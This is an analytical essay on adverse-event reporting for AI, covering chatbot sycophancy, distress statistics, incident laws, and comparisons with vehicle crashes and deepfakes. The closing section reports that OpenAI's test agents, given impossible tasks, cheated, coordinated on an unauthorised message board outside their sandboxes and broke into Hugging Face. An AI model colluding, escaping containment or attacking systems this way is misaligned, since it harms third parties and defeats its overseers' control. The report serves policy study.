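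A suspected cause is also easier to test in software. Doctors can rarely give a patient a suspect drug again to see what happens, but a developer can send the same conversation to the old and new versions thousands of times. This would have worked well for the flattery of April 2025. It works less well for a delusion that grows over several weeks, because the user would have written different messages if the model had answered differently, and replaying the original messages doesn't capture that.

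A more serious difficulty is that people may not recognise the harm. A patient whose skin turns yellow knows that something is wrong, but someone who comes to believe, with a chatbot's encouragement, that they have a special mission may think the chatbot is wonderful and give it a thumbs-up. Reports from families and doctors would help, as they do for drugs, but a person who depends on a chatbot may hide their use of it.

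Complaints can even mislead. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes the new model as less sycophantic and says that it gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often. Many users were furious. In the week after the release, Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 Reddit posts complaining about the change, at least 30% of which involved emotional support or attachment. An administrator who only counted complaints might have concluded that the safer model was the more dangerous one. The reaction also suggests that developers should take care in withdrawing a model that people depend on.

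Social media is biased towards whatever people enjoy sharing. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter crudely pooled reports about the April update, and that this helped force OpenAI to roll it back. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives and partners with "spiritual delusions" that ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged. These were long, individual stories, and OpenAI did not respond to them as quickly. Dai and colleagues write that OpenAI has never published a post explicitly about these delusions. That now seems too harsh, since the company's October 2025 post discusses delusions and mania at length, though it came six months after the rollback.

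### What developers can see in their logs

A drug maker doesn't know what happens to most of the people who take its pills. The developer of a hosted chatbot has a record of the conversations, so it can look for harms that nobody has reported and also count the users who had no problem. In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of distress:

| Sign of distress | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
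|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These small percentages represent large numbers of people. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the first group at 560,000 people a week and the second at 1.2 million. Some people are in more than one group.

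Estimates of how commonly people use chatbots for emotional support depend heavily on whether the denominator is messages or users. OpenAI's economists found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. But *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites surveys in which between 24% and 48.7% of users turned to language models for mental health. Both could be true, because someone who asks for help with a panic attack once a month may send hundreds of messages about other things.

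These estimates are also uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledges, because a system that looks for something rare will produce many false alarms. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania. If the system detects 80% of them and wrongly flags three in every 10,000 other users, it will flag 0.07% of all users, and more than 40% of those flags will be mistakes. Even clinicians who graded ChatGPT's answers in such conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

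Even a perfect count would not show how much of this distress ChatGPT caused, since people had psychosis and suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed. In an A/B test, a developer can assign versions to users at random and check whether signs of mania become more common among those who get the new one. Because these signs are rare, the test would need a very large number of users, which ChatGPT has. OpenAI had this kind of experiment in April 2025 but measured the wrong outcome.

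Looking for distress intrudes on privacy. A program has to examine conversations that people may have had with ChatGPT because they did not want to tell anybody else. Posts about therapy in the Reddit study were more than twice as likely as the average post to mention worries about privacy. Some dangers appear only across several conversations, so a company has to keep information for longer to notice them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can consult in later chats. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its own tests, the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes, and a mistaken note that someone is suicidal could affect how ChatGPT treats that person.

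Companies can reduce this drawback by studying groups of conversations. Anthropic's Clio system sorts people's chats with the company's model, Claude, into clusters that Claude then labels. Dai and colleagues point out that logs show what people did with a chatbot, while reports show what they thought was wrong. Clio might show that many people discuss their medication with Claude, but learning that the advice was bad would take a complaint or a closer look.

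The developer also decides what to count and whether to publish it, and it has reasons to be cautious. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a court has combined mental health lawsuits over ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. A regulator could address this by copying Sentinel. It could choose a question, perhaps because of a cluster of worrying reports, and have several developers answer it from their own logs. The regulator would then get rates for different models without reading anyone's conversations.

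## Adverse-event reporting to government: proposals and laws

A regulator can query a chatbot company's logs only if a law allows it. So far, governments have mostly passed laws that instead require developers to report rare and severe events. Research that influenced some of these laws recommended a much broader system, in which ordinary users would report minor problems too.

### A short compulsory list, and voluntary reports for the rest

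Gailmard and colleagues want the US government to run an adverse-event reporting system for AI. They argue that regulators know too little about AI to write good rules, partly because companies don't share their evidence. For example, Anthropic's chief executive warned publicly about biological weapons on the basis of internal studies that outsiders couldn't read.

The plan would require developers of core AI models to report a narrow class of severe events, such as security breaches and failures that endanger people's safety. Reporting less serious harms would be voluntary and open to users and to businesses that build on the models. For example, a developer would have to tell the government if its model had helped someone attack a power station. A person whose chatbot had urged them to stop taking their medication could choose to report it.

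A company that reported promptly and openly would avoid punishment, unless it had been wilfully negligent. Officials would regularly revise the list of events that must be reported, and legislators could give the rules an expiry date to force a review. Reports would go to existing agencies where possible, so the FDA would receive reports of faulty AI medical devices and ASRS would receive reports of problems in cockpits. A central office might help the agencies coordinate.

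### How well the evidence supports the plan

To choose these features, Gailmard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems in public health, transport and digital security. They then checked which features appear in 11 systems, including FAERS for drugs, VAERS for vaccines and ASRS for aviation safety.

The comparison shows that governments can build systems with these features, but not that the features make the systems work. It records whether a system protects reporters from lawsuits, for instance, but not how many reports it receives or how much harm it prevents. The 11 systems also include fewer than 11 separate examples of reporting. MedWatch is an FDA programme whose drug reports end up in FAERS, which has its own entry, and the Vaccine Safety Datalink searches health records instead of collecting reports.

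The best-supported recommendation is to combine compulsory and voluntary reporting. FAERS and MedWatch both do this, and a new American system for cyberattacks is meant to. It also makes sense because manufacturers know things that users don't, and voluntary systems miss most cases. But compulsion doesn't guarantee reports either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that many people required to report vaccine reactions don't.

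The case for starting with a narrow list is weaker. Gailmard and colleagues cite Sentinel as the precedent, but Sentinel searches health records for harms that researchers have chosen, while reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for. Gailmard and colleagues praise FAERS because the FDA doesn't have to specify the risks in advance. A narrow compulsory list therefore makes sense only if voluntary reporting works well.

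The evidence on legal protection is mixed. Four of the 11 systems clearly shield at least some reporters from liability, and three offer no formal protection. One of those three, run by CERT/CC, has still helped coordinate responses to thousands of software vulnerabilities. Its reporters, like doctors, often describe problems with someone else's product. Protection probably matters more when reporters may be at fault, as with pilots, though few railway companies joined the system modelled on ASRS.

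The main example of regular revision is California's data breach law, which legislators have amended several times to cover new kinds of information, such as biometric data. This shows that revision is feasible, though not that it reduced harm. Revision is still a sensible precaution because AI changes so quickly.

Using existing agencies would save money and avoid duplicate reports, and it works well for products that already have a regulator. But a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious regulator. Someone who thought ChatGPT was reinforcing a relative's delusions would not know whether to tell the FDA, which regulates medical devices, or the Federal Trade Commission, which deals with deceptive products.

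Gailmard and colleagues also recommend partnerships with universities. They cite RADAR, a project begun in 1998 that brought academics together to investigate suspicious drug reactions and identified some of them faster than the FDA did alone. The project's own researchers made this comparison, so they had an interest in the result, but it is closer to a test than anything in the table of 11 systems.

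### The California report

Governor Gavin Newsom requested the California report in September 2024, and it appeared in June 2025. It too recommends starting with a narrow list, requiring reports from developers, accepting voluntary reports from users, and using existing regulatory powers. Gailmard and Spence helped write it and their co-author Ho was a senior adviser, so it does not independently confirm their proposal.

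Bommasani and colleagues expect reporting to work best for dangers that companies and regulators both want to reduce. An airline has good reason to want fewer crashes, but a chatbot company may have less reason to report excessive flattery if users enjoy it and keep coming back.

They also suggest that a developer could earn an exemption from compulsory reporting by testing its model sufficiently before release and publishing a summary of the results. This seems unwise, because the main purpose of reporting is to catch what tests miss. OpenAI's April 2025 update, for example, did well on the company's standard tests.

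They also suggest that companies that host models could publish how many people download or use each one. This would provide at least a rough figure for the missing denominator, a problem that Gailmard and colleagues leave unsolved. It would also cover open-weight models, which their developers can't track.

### What the laws require

The California report did not endorse any bill, but an analysis for a California State Assembly committee says that Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) "seeks to implement" the report's recommendations. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The table compares it with a similar law in New York, two duties in the EU's AI Act, and SB 243, a separate California law on companion chatbots.

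| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities | No routine publication |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |
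| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymised totals every year from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority | Anonymised totals every year from 2028 |
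| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | None: a yearly count of referrals to crisis services | Every year from 1 July 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention | Data from the reports |

**Article 73** requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents but not near misses. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The 15-day group includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

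Article 73 will probably produce few reports for some time, because it depends on a system being high-risk and the rules for high-risk systems have been delayed. A package of amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The dates for other high-risk systems, mainly AI in regulated products, moved to 2028, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* also describes.

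**Article 55** has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. It covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act identifies mainly by the amount of computing used to train them. A voluntary code of practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, adds the same reporting deadlines as Article 73, plus a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights. Under the European Commission's reporting template, companies first report what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the definitive cause in the final report, a sequence similar to the one nuclear plants follow.

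**SB 53** applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
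- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a model must also give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. The threshold was 100 deaths in an earlier draft described in the committee analysis.

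These definitions leave gaps. For example, the theft of a frontier model's weights would not be reportable if nobody was hurt. The fourth category is broader, because a model's deception can count before it harms anyone. It resembles the nuclear rule that requires a plant to report a prohibited condition even if nothing has leaked.

The RAISE Act originally had its own definition of an incident, but the final version adopts California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, published on the New York State Senate's website, puts the new office in the Department of Financial Services.

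New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that this period begins once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company therefore can't delay the report by prolonging its investigation. In practice, developers covered by both laws will have to meet New York's deadline.

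As signed into law in October 2025, **SB 243** requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. Each year, operators must report how many referrals they made and describe their procedures, without identifying any users. The state will publish data from these reports.

### Which laws could reveal a pattern

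SB 53, the RAISE Act and Article 55 follow the aviation and nuclear approach to reporting. This approach suits the dangers these laws mainly address, since a developer should not need many complaints to recognise that its model has helped with a chemical attack.

Article 73 is closer to the rules for medical products. Its deadlines match those in the EU's Medical Device Regulation, and it covers breaches of fundamental rights, which may be visible only across many cases. For example, a hiring system's discrimination against women might show up only in the results for thousands of applicants. The provider must report a breach once it learns of the breach and has reason to think its system was responsible.

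The AI Act leaves out trend reporting, the part of the medical device rules that would be most useful here. A device manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of minor incidents if it could change the balance of the device's benefits and risks. The maker of a high-risk AI system must collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale, but does not have to report such trends to a regulator.

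SB 243 is the only one of these laws that routinely collects numbers about events that may each seem minor to a regulator. Those numbers will be hard to interpret, partly because the law doesn't require operators to report how many users they have. If an operator with one million users reports 3,000 referrals and one with ten million users reports 6,000, the first operator's rate is five times as high (0.3% against 0.06%), but the reports would show only that it made half as many referrals. Even if the user counts were known, a high rate could mean that the chatbot harms people, that it attracts people who are already distressed, or that the operator is good at noticing distress, since an operator whose system missed every suicidal user would report zero referrals.

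The April 2025 ChatGPT update, which spread flattery across millions of conversations, is an example of what the laws would miss. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not have covered it because no single incident came near their thresholds. Article 55 would have required a report only if OpenAI had learned of a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. SB 243's yearly reports, had they already been required, would have covered ChatGPT only if it counts as a companion chatbot, which is debatable. The 2025 figures would then have been due in July 2026, more than a year after OpenAI withdrew the faulty version, and would have combined every version used that year into one total.

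### What outsiders can report

California and New York both let members of the public report critical safety incidents. California's portal is already open, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and people can use it confidentially. New York's form has the same four questions as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model.

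These channels are much narrower than the voluntary half of Gailmard and colleagues' plan. Outsiders may report only the same severe events as developers, and they have to explain why an event qualifies. Someone who got dangerous medical advice from a chatbot would have no such explanation to give. Outsiders would also rarely know whether a company had been using the model internally. Former employees and specialist researchers are probably best placed to use these channels.

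The channels don't work much like vulnerability disclosure either. California's office may pass reports to the governor, legislators, federal officials and other state agencies, but the law doesn't require it to alert the developer or other developers whose models may share the problem. A researcher with a universal jailbreak would still have to contact each developer. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a way to contact them, but it sets no deadline for a reply.

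The California report had recommended more help for such researchers, including a safe harbour for independent evaluators and a system for sending one finding to everyone it affects. SB 53 adopted neither, but it does protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents who warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

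Bommasani and colleagues note that people in the EU can complain to a national authority about violations of the AI Act. This may help a job applicant who suspects discrimination. However, a complaint alleges that somebody broke the law, and a person who has had a worrying experience may not know whether anyone did. SB 243 gives users no reporting channel, but it lets people sue if an operator's violation of the law harms them.

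### Lawsuits, trivial reports and weak agencies

One objection to compulsory reporting is that companies would be creating evidence that could be used to sue them. They might then investigate less, or decide that an ambiguous event doesn't need to be reported. California and New York partly address this by exempting incident reports from public-records requests. That keeps reports away from journalists and competitors, but it probably wouldn't stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own copy.

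The fines for failing to report may be too small to persuade a developer to report an incident when it expects a very large lawsuit. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million, and only against developers whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The maximum fine is therefore less than 0.2% of the group's revenue for that year. New York allows up to $3 million for repeated violations.

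Gailmard and colleagues propose a safe harbour for honest reporters. But if it covered severe events, a company could escape punishment for a disaster by reporting it quickly. Aviation avoids this by excluding accidents from the immunity that ASRS reporters can earn. The new AI laws include a compulsory system like aviation's for accidents, but nothing like ASRS. A reasonable compromise would be for AI regulators to promise, as the FAA does, only that they won't use the report itself.

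Secrecy also limits what other companies can learn. Only a few companies train frontier models, so the yearly totals may be very small, and a total alone won't help engineers prevent further incidents. The California report suggested letting agencies share anonymised findings with other developers. SB 53 doesn't list developers among those who may receive reports, although the state could include more detail in its yearly summary.

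Another worry is that trivial reports will bury the important ones. Gailmard and colleagues therefore want a narrow list, although they acknowledge that it may leave out known problems such as bias. According to Sidhu and colleagues, researchers at CSET instead favour compulsory reporting of all incidents and near misses. Supporters of a broad duty argue that harms that look insignificant individually can be severe in total.

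A duty to report every bad chatbot answer would be unworkable. But AI regulators could use statistics to screen short voluntary reports from users, as drug regulators do, and ask developers for totals of minor failures from their logs instead of a separate form for each one. They would also have to guard against fabricated reports like those about SQLite.

Agencies may lack the capacity to use the reports they receive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyberattack reports will cost CISA billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far greater. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by Gailmard, Spence and Ho, argues that governments can start small and work with outside partners, without creating a large new agency.

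Starting small is reasonable for a short list of severe events, but less so for millions of minor ones. Gailmard and colleagues cite CISA as an agency that does a lot on a relatively modest budget, which they put at just under $3 billion. They also mention that the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had $10 million for 2024, about 1/300 as much. The National Vulnerability Database developed a backlog when reports arrived faster than its staff could process them.

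Under California's law, the Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report from a frontier developer, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. This keeps a small staff from having to read too many reports, but a serious warning from the public might go unread. The office could reduce that risk with little extra work by using software to group similar public reports and having an official look when several people independently describe the same problem.

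## Counting harm per use: automated vehicles against deepfakes

Grouping similar reports could show California's officials which problems to examine first, but not which company's product is more dangerous. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that people report

A count can therefore rise because a product has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because people have become readier to complain. Suppose a regulator receives 40 reports of harm from chatbot A and 60 from chatbot B:

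| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 60 |
| Users | 1 million | 10 million |
| Reports per million users | 40 | 6 |
| Share of harms reported | 10% | 1% |
| Actual harms | 400 | 6,000 |
| Actual harms per million users | 400 | 600 |

Product B has more reported harms than product A, but A has nearly seven times as many per user. If A's users report one harm in ten and B's users report only one in a hundred, B is the more dangerous product. Reporting rates for reactions to drugs and vaccines vary almost as much.

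A regulator that relies on complaints usually knows only the first row of this table.

### Why vehicles are the favourable case

Most of the table can be filled in for self-driving cars, because companies have to report crashes, some publish how far their cars have driven, and human drivers provide a baseline.

The crash reports go to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA first issued its reporting order in 2021, and the current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

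| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, but none of the above | 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

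The deadlines start when the company hears of the crash, whether from its own sensors, a customer or a newspaper, and it must report even if it hasn't verified the facts. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The order named 106 companies in May 2026, when NHTSA announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it would keep the requirements unchanged. NHTSA also plans to make them a permanent regulation. Otherwise they lapse in April 2028.

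NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* states that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. In its May notice, NHTSA declined to add mileage, saying that the order gives early warning of defects and is not meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can request mileage when it investigates. Omitting mileage is reasonable for finding defects, since one crash may reveal a faulty design, but without it nobody can fairly compare the public crash counts.

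The distances come from state reporting and from companies. California has long required companies that test autonomous vehicles to report their miles. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes new rules that expand collision reporting and again require mileage. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that these duties overlap with the federal order. The robotaxi company Waymo also publishes its driverless miles by city, which totaled about 221 million by March 2026.

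Companies report minor scrapes that human drivers never would, so comparing all their crashes with police records of human crashes would make automated vehicles look much more dangerous than they are. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American road safety institute IIHS, describes how researchers avoided this by counting only crashes serious enough for a police report, which they judged to be 22% of the 736 crashes with the automation on. They could calculate rates only for Waymo, the one company with mileage figures. Its cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million miles, which was 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places.

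Waymo's own comparison is more favorable. The company claims 94% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 47 fewer crashes, which implies about three where 50 would be expected. Waymo chose the method, but it updates its figures on the federal order's reporting schedule, and outsiders can compare its crashes with the federal data.

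Driver assistance is harder to measure, because the cars belong to private owners and many of the cars can't send crash data to the manufacturer. Consumer Reports (2026) cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other from federal investigators after a month. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data immediately will report more crashes than one that waits for customers to call, even if its system is safer. The same problem arose with chatbots A and B, and it arises here even though reporting is compulsory and backed by heavy fines.

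Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential, including the description of what happened. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) question how much the public can learn from such redacted records. Three fatal crashes are a good reason to investigate, but we can't tell whether the systems are more or less dangerous than an unaided driver without knowing how far Teslas drove on them.

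### Phases instead of rates

Most AI products have no crash order and no odometer. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose treating their incidents as health agencies treat the first months of an epidemic. Case counts are then late, incomplete and swollen by publicity, but officials still have to decide what to do. So they estimate which stage the epidemic has reached, which takes less precision than estimating a rate. The proposal has six phases for a type of AI harm:

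- **No evidenced occurrence:** nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened.
- **Rare occurrence:** incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate for the amount of use.
- **Rapid expansion and unmitigated:** incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist.
- **Endemic and unmitigated:** the rate has settled at a high level.
- **Endemic and mitigated:** incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
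- **Rare and mitigated:** incidents are infrequent and mild because the controls work.

A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for instance if a safeguard stops working. The phase is meant to guide the response. Officials might only monitor a rare harm but investigate one that is expanding.

To infer the phase, analysts first correct for late reports. If only 60% of a month's incidents have usually come to light by now, six known incidents suggest a true total of about ten. Analysts then divide by a measure of use and adjust for press attention, which Google searches can roughly indicate. Finally, they compare each month with the average for the whole period and look at the trend over three months. A clear upward trend means rapid expansion. Otherwise, analysts classify the phase by its level, and a high plateau counts as endemic and unmitigated.

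### What the news missed about vehicles

The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers build largely from news reports. It held 75 incidents involving automated vehicles from July 2014 to February 2025. California requires companies to report every testing collision within ten days, so Abraham and colleagues could check whether the news gave an accurate picture.

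The two series matched poorly. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between them was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Shifting the news data by two months to allow for slow reporting raised it only to 0.20. With phases assigned to each series separately, the two agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance.

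In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi reportedly hit a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet, and Cruise stopped operating. Its collisions in the California data fell almost to zero. In the news-based series, the risk appeared to rise over the next six months because the press was paying more attention. The increase was small enough to be chance, but anyone using that series to judge whether the shutdown had reduced crashes would have got the wrong answer.

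The phase rules also work poorly with such sparse data. More than half of the months had no incidents, so a single incident put a month above average, and the method labelled no month "rare".

Abraham and colleagues also divided the news incidents by California's test mileage from December 2020 to November 2024. There were 39 incidents in 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million, and the rate drifted downwards. They take the decline as a sign that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, explains the number of incidents. The evidence is thin, because a trend at least this steep would appear by chance about 27% of the time. The 39 incidents also seem to include a 2021 allegation that Tesla had misrepresented its driver assistance, which was not a crash and was unrelated to those miles.

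The researchers conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one input. To show how, they read the news reports without consulting the official collision data and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its exit in 2023. This was a weak test of expert judgement, though such judgement probably is better than the formula, because the researchers already knew the industry's history and assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that incidents mostly follow mileage. That assumption rules out the change a regulator would most want to detect. They acknowledge that they had found changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each one was.

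### Deepfakes, with no odometer

Deepfakes are fake images, video or audio of real people, and fraudsters use them to impersonate relatives and company bosses. Nobody has to report a deepfake, and the total number made is unknown. There is also no obvious baseline for comparison, since a criminal without a cloned voice might have sent a forged email instead.

The database had 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Abraham and colleagues counted the stars that programmers had given to eight deepfake tools on GitHub as a stand-in for use, giving older stars less weight. After adjusting for the stars and for Google searches, they found a sudden rise in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The adjusted level stayed high for all 43 remaining months, a pattern they call endemic and unmitigated.

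The rise persisted through many changes to the statistical settings, but every version relied on stars, which programmers use to bookmark a tool. Stars don't show how often anyone uses the tool, and they miss people who make deepfakes with a phone app or a website. If the number of those people grew sharply after 2022, the calculation would count some of the extra use as extra risk. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not harm per use.

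The researchers also chose the label "unmitigated" by judgement, not from the numbers. The six-phase rules gave "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers overrode that result because nobody had shown that any measure had reduced the risk at a structural level. Their choice may be right, and they want experts to make such judgements, but another panel could have chosen differently.

They also found that deepfake risk fell after TikTok tightened its policy in August 2020, but not after later measures such as the EU AI Act. They infer that rules work when they apply to a platform that can enforce them. That is plausible, but the database held so few deepfakes in 2020 that a handful of stories could have produced the fall. The contrast with vehicles is more convincing. Uber suspended its tests within nine days of a fatal crash in 2018, whereas nobody can withdraw deepfake software once people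 have copied it thousands of times.

### How far to trust a database of news stories

Incident databases reflect what the press chooses to cover. Journalists are more likely to cover a death than a thousand small losses, and a new kind of scam than the same scam two years later. Volunteers also affect the count. Sidhu and colleagues mention that the AI Incident Database has a leaderboard to encourage more submissions, so an enthusiastic contributor can raise the number of reports.

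The database also influences news coverage. In early 2026 a post on the database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the Guardian ran a headline about fraud "on an industrial scale" and attributed the finding to a study. Such coverage could easily prompt more stories, which would then enter the database.

These collections are still useful for learning that a kind of harm exists and how it happens, because one well-documented case is enough for that. They are a poor basis for saying that AI is becoming more dangerous, or that one company's AI is worse than another's.

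### A denominator for general-purpose models

A mile is a fairly natural unit for a car. There is no equally good unit for a model that writes code, discusses people's marriages and runs errands online:

| Unit | Harms it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Those that build up in one person, such as emotional dependence | Someone who asks one question a month counts as much as someone who chats all day |
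| Conversations | Single bad answers, such as a wrong dose | A conversation may have two messages or two thousand |
| Tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes | Few, though companies already count them for billing | A wordier model looks safer |
| Agent hours | Damage by AI agents working unsupervised, such as deleted files | A faster agent can do more damage in an hour |

Tokens are probably the worst unit for counting use, though the most tempting. If a new version of a model writes ten times as much private reasoning before giving the same answers, its harms per token fall by 90% even though people are no safer.

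A better unit would fit the harm and count only the occasions on which that harm could happen. Suppose two chatbots each give dangerous advice in 0.5% of conversations about medication. If medication comes up in 1% of the first chatbot's conversations and 10% of the second's, the second will look ten times as dangerous per conversation, although its medical advice is just as good. The road safety researchers avoided a similar mistake by comparing Waymo with people driving in the same cities. For agents, a suitable unit might be hours spent with permission to delete files or spend money.

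The developer of a hosted chatbot has most of these figures in its usage logs. When another company builds a product on the model, the developer can count the tokens, but that company knows how many customers it has and is more likely to hear their complaints. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of trouble are scattered among developers, cloud providers and the businesses that use their models. For open-weight models, the download counts that the California report suggested publishing are a poor guide to usage, since one download might serve a million people or none.

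Developers could publish a lot of data without releasing conversations or exposing anyone. A quarterly table might give the approximate number of users, conversations and agent hours for each major version of a model, with separate figures for sensitive subjects such as medication and suicide. It would also give the number of harms developers had confirmed and the methods they used to look for them. Sidhu and colleagues warn that people can sometimes recover personal information even from aggregated data, so developers should leave out any category with only a few users.

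Rounding usage figures would protect most commercial secrets. The share of harms that people report may differ tenfold between products, so it hardly matters whether a chatbot has 48 or 52 million users. A company that won't reveal even a rounded total could set its first quarter's usage at 100 and publish later quarters relative to that, which would still show whether harms were growing faster than use. The exact figures could go to a regulator in confidence. Waymo publishes its mileage city by city in a competitive business, though other companies may object that publishing usage would show rivals which products are doing well.

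A developer would still not know what share of harms go unreported, but could estimate it by examining a random sample of users, whether or not they had complained. If chatbot A's developer checked 100,000 users and found 40 who had come to harm, the rate would be about 400 per million. With only 40 complaints per million, that would mean one harm in ten was being reported. The check would intrude on privacy and miss harms that never show up in the text, but it would involve only a small fraction of a large chatbot's users and would need repeating only occasionally.

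## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: a case for the aviation and nuclear model

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. This was a single event, and it was clearly serious even without usage figures. The main model involved had never been on sale, so outsiders could not test it. Most of what the public knows about its behaviour comes from OpenAI and from three researchers who spent six days at the company's offices.

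### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities in software. To measure the models' full abilities, the company had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products. It ran each agent in a **sandbox**, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent off the internet and away from other agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from a research model the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, played a smaller part.

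Some of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a system that supplied them with software packages. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

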